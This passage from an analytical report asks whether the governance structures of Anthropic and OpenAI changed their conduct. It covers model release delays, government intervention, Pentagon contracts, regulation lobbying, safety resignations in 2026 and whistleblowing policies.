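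The best evidence that a mission-bound structure changed an outcome is testimony that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee formally requested two delays. Nothing comparable is public about Anthropic's Trust. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public after the model proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. That decision probably cost Anthropic revenue, but it appears in the public record as the company's decision, with no mention of the trustees.

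The US government then intervened at both companies. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. Officials were concerned about what the models could do, and the companies' different structures did not exempt either of them.

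Outside rules may soon go further than ownership structures have. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The safety index found that almost no developer had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, so the deadline would require something no trust or foundation had achieved. Three bills in Congress would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

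### Contracts and lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI both have mission-bound structures, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI announced its own agreement. Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's refusal, and no public document shows that Anthropic's Trust or board made him do it.

Amodei's decision is still evidence against the claim that the need for capital always determines what developers do, because it risked Anthropic's relations with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Founder control may have helped by protecting him from angry shareholders, although Anthropic was still private and its investors had little power to remove him. The companies acted alike on military work in general. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026.

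OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, while OpenAI opposed it even though a nonprofit controlled the company.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but considered current models low-risk.

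By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier developers.

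Employees with concerns have other options. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers in the safety index that had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute rated Anthropic's policy 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4, so ownership made almost no difference to quality. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers, whoever owns them, to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

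The resignations suggest that some people inside both mission-bound companies doubted the existing safeguards were enough. They don't show that Meta or SpaceX is safer, since a company that recruits people because they worry about extinction is more likely to lose some of them over that worry, and to attract attention when it does. Neither the Trust nor the Foundation is known to have changed a policy in response to the resignations.

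Following Bengio's advice could also weaken the structures meant to restrain these companies. OpenAI's employees forced its board to take Sam Altman back in 2023, and Anthropic's employees may one day have a vote on one of the Trust's directors. If the most safety-minded employees have left by then, those who were more comfortable staying will make such decisions.
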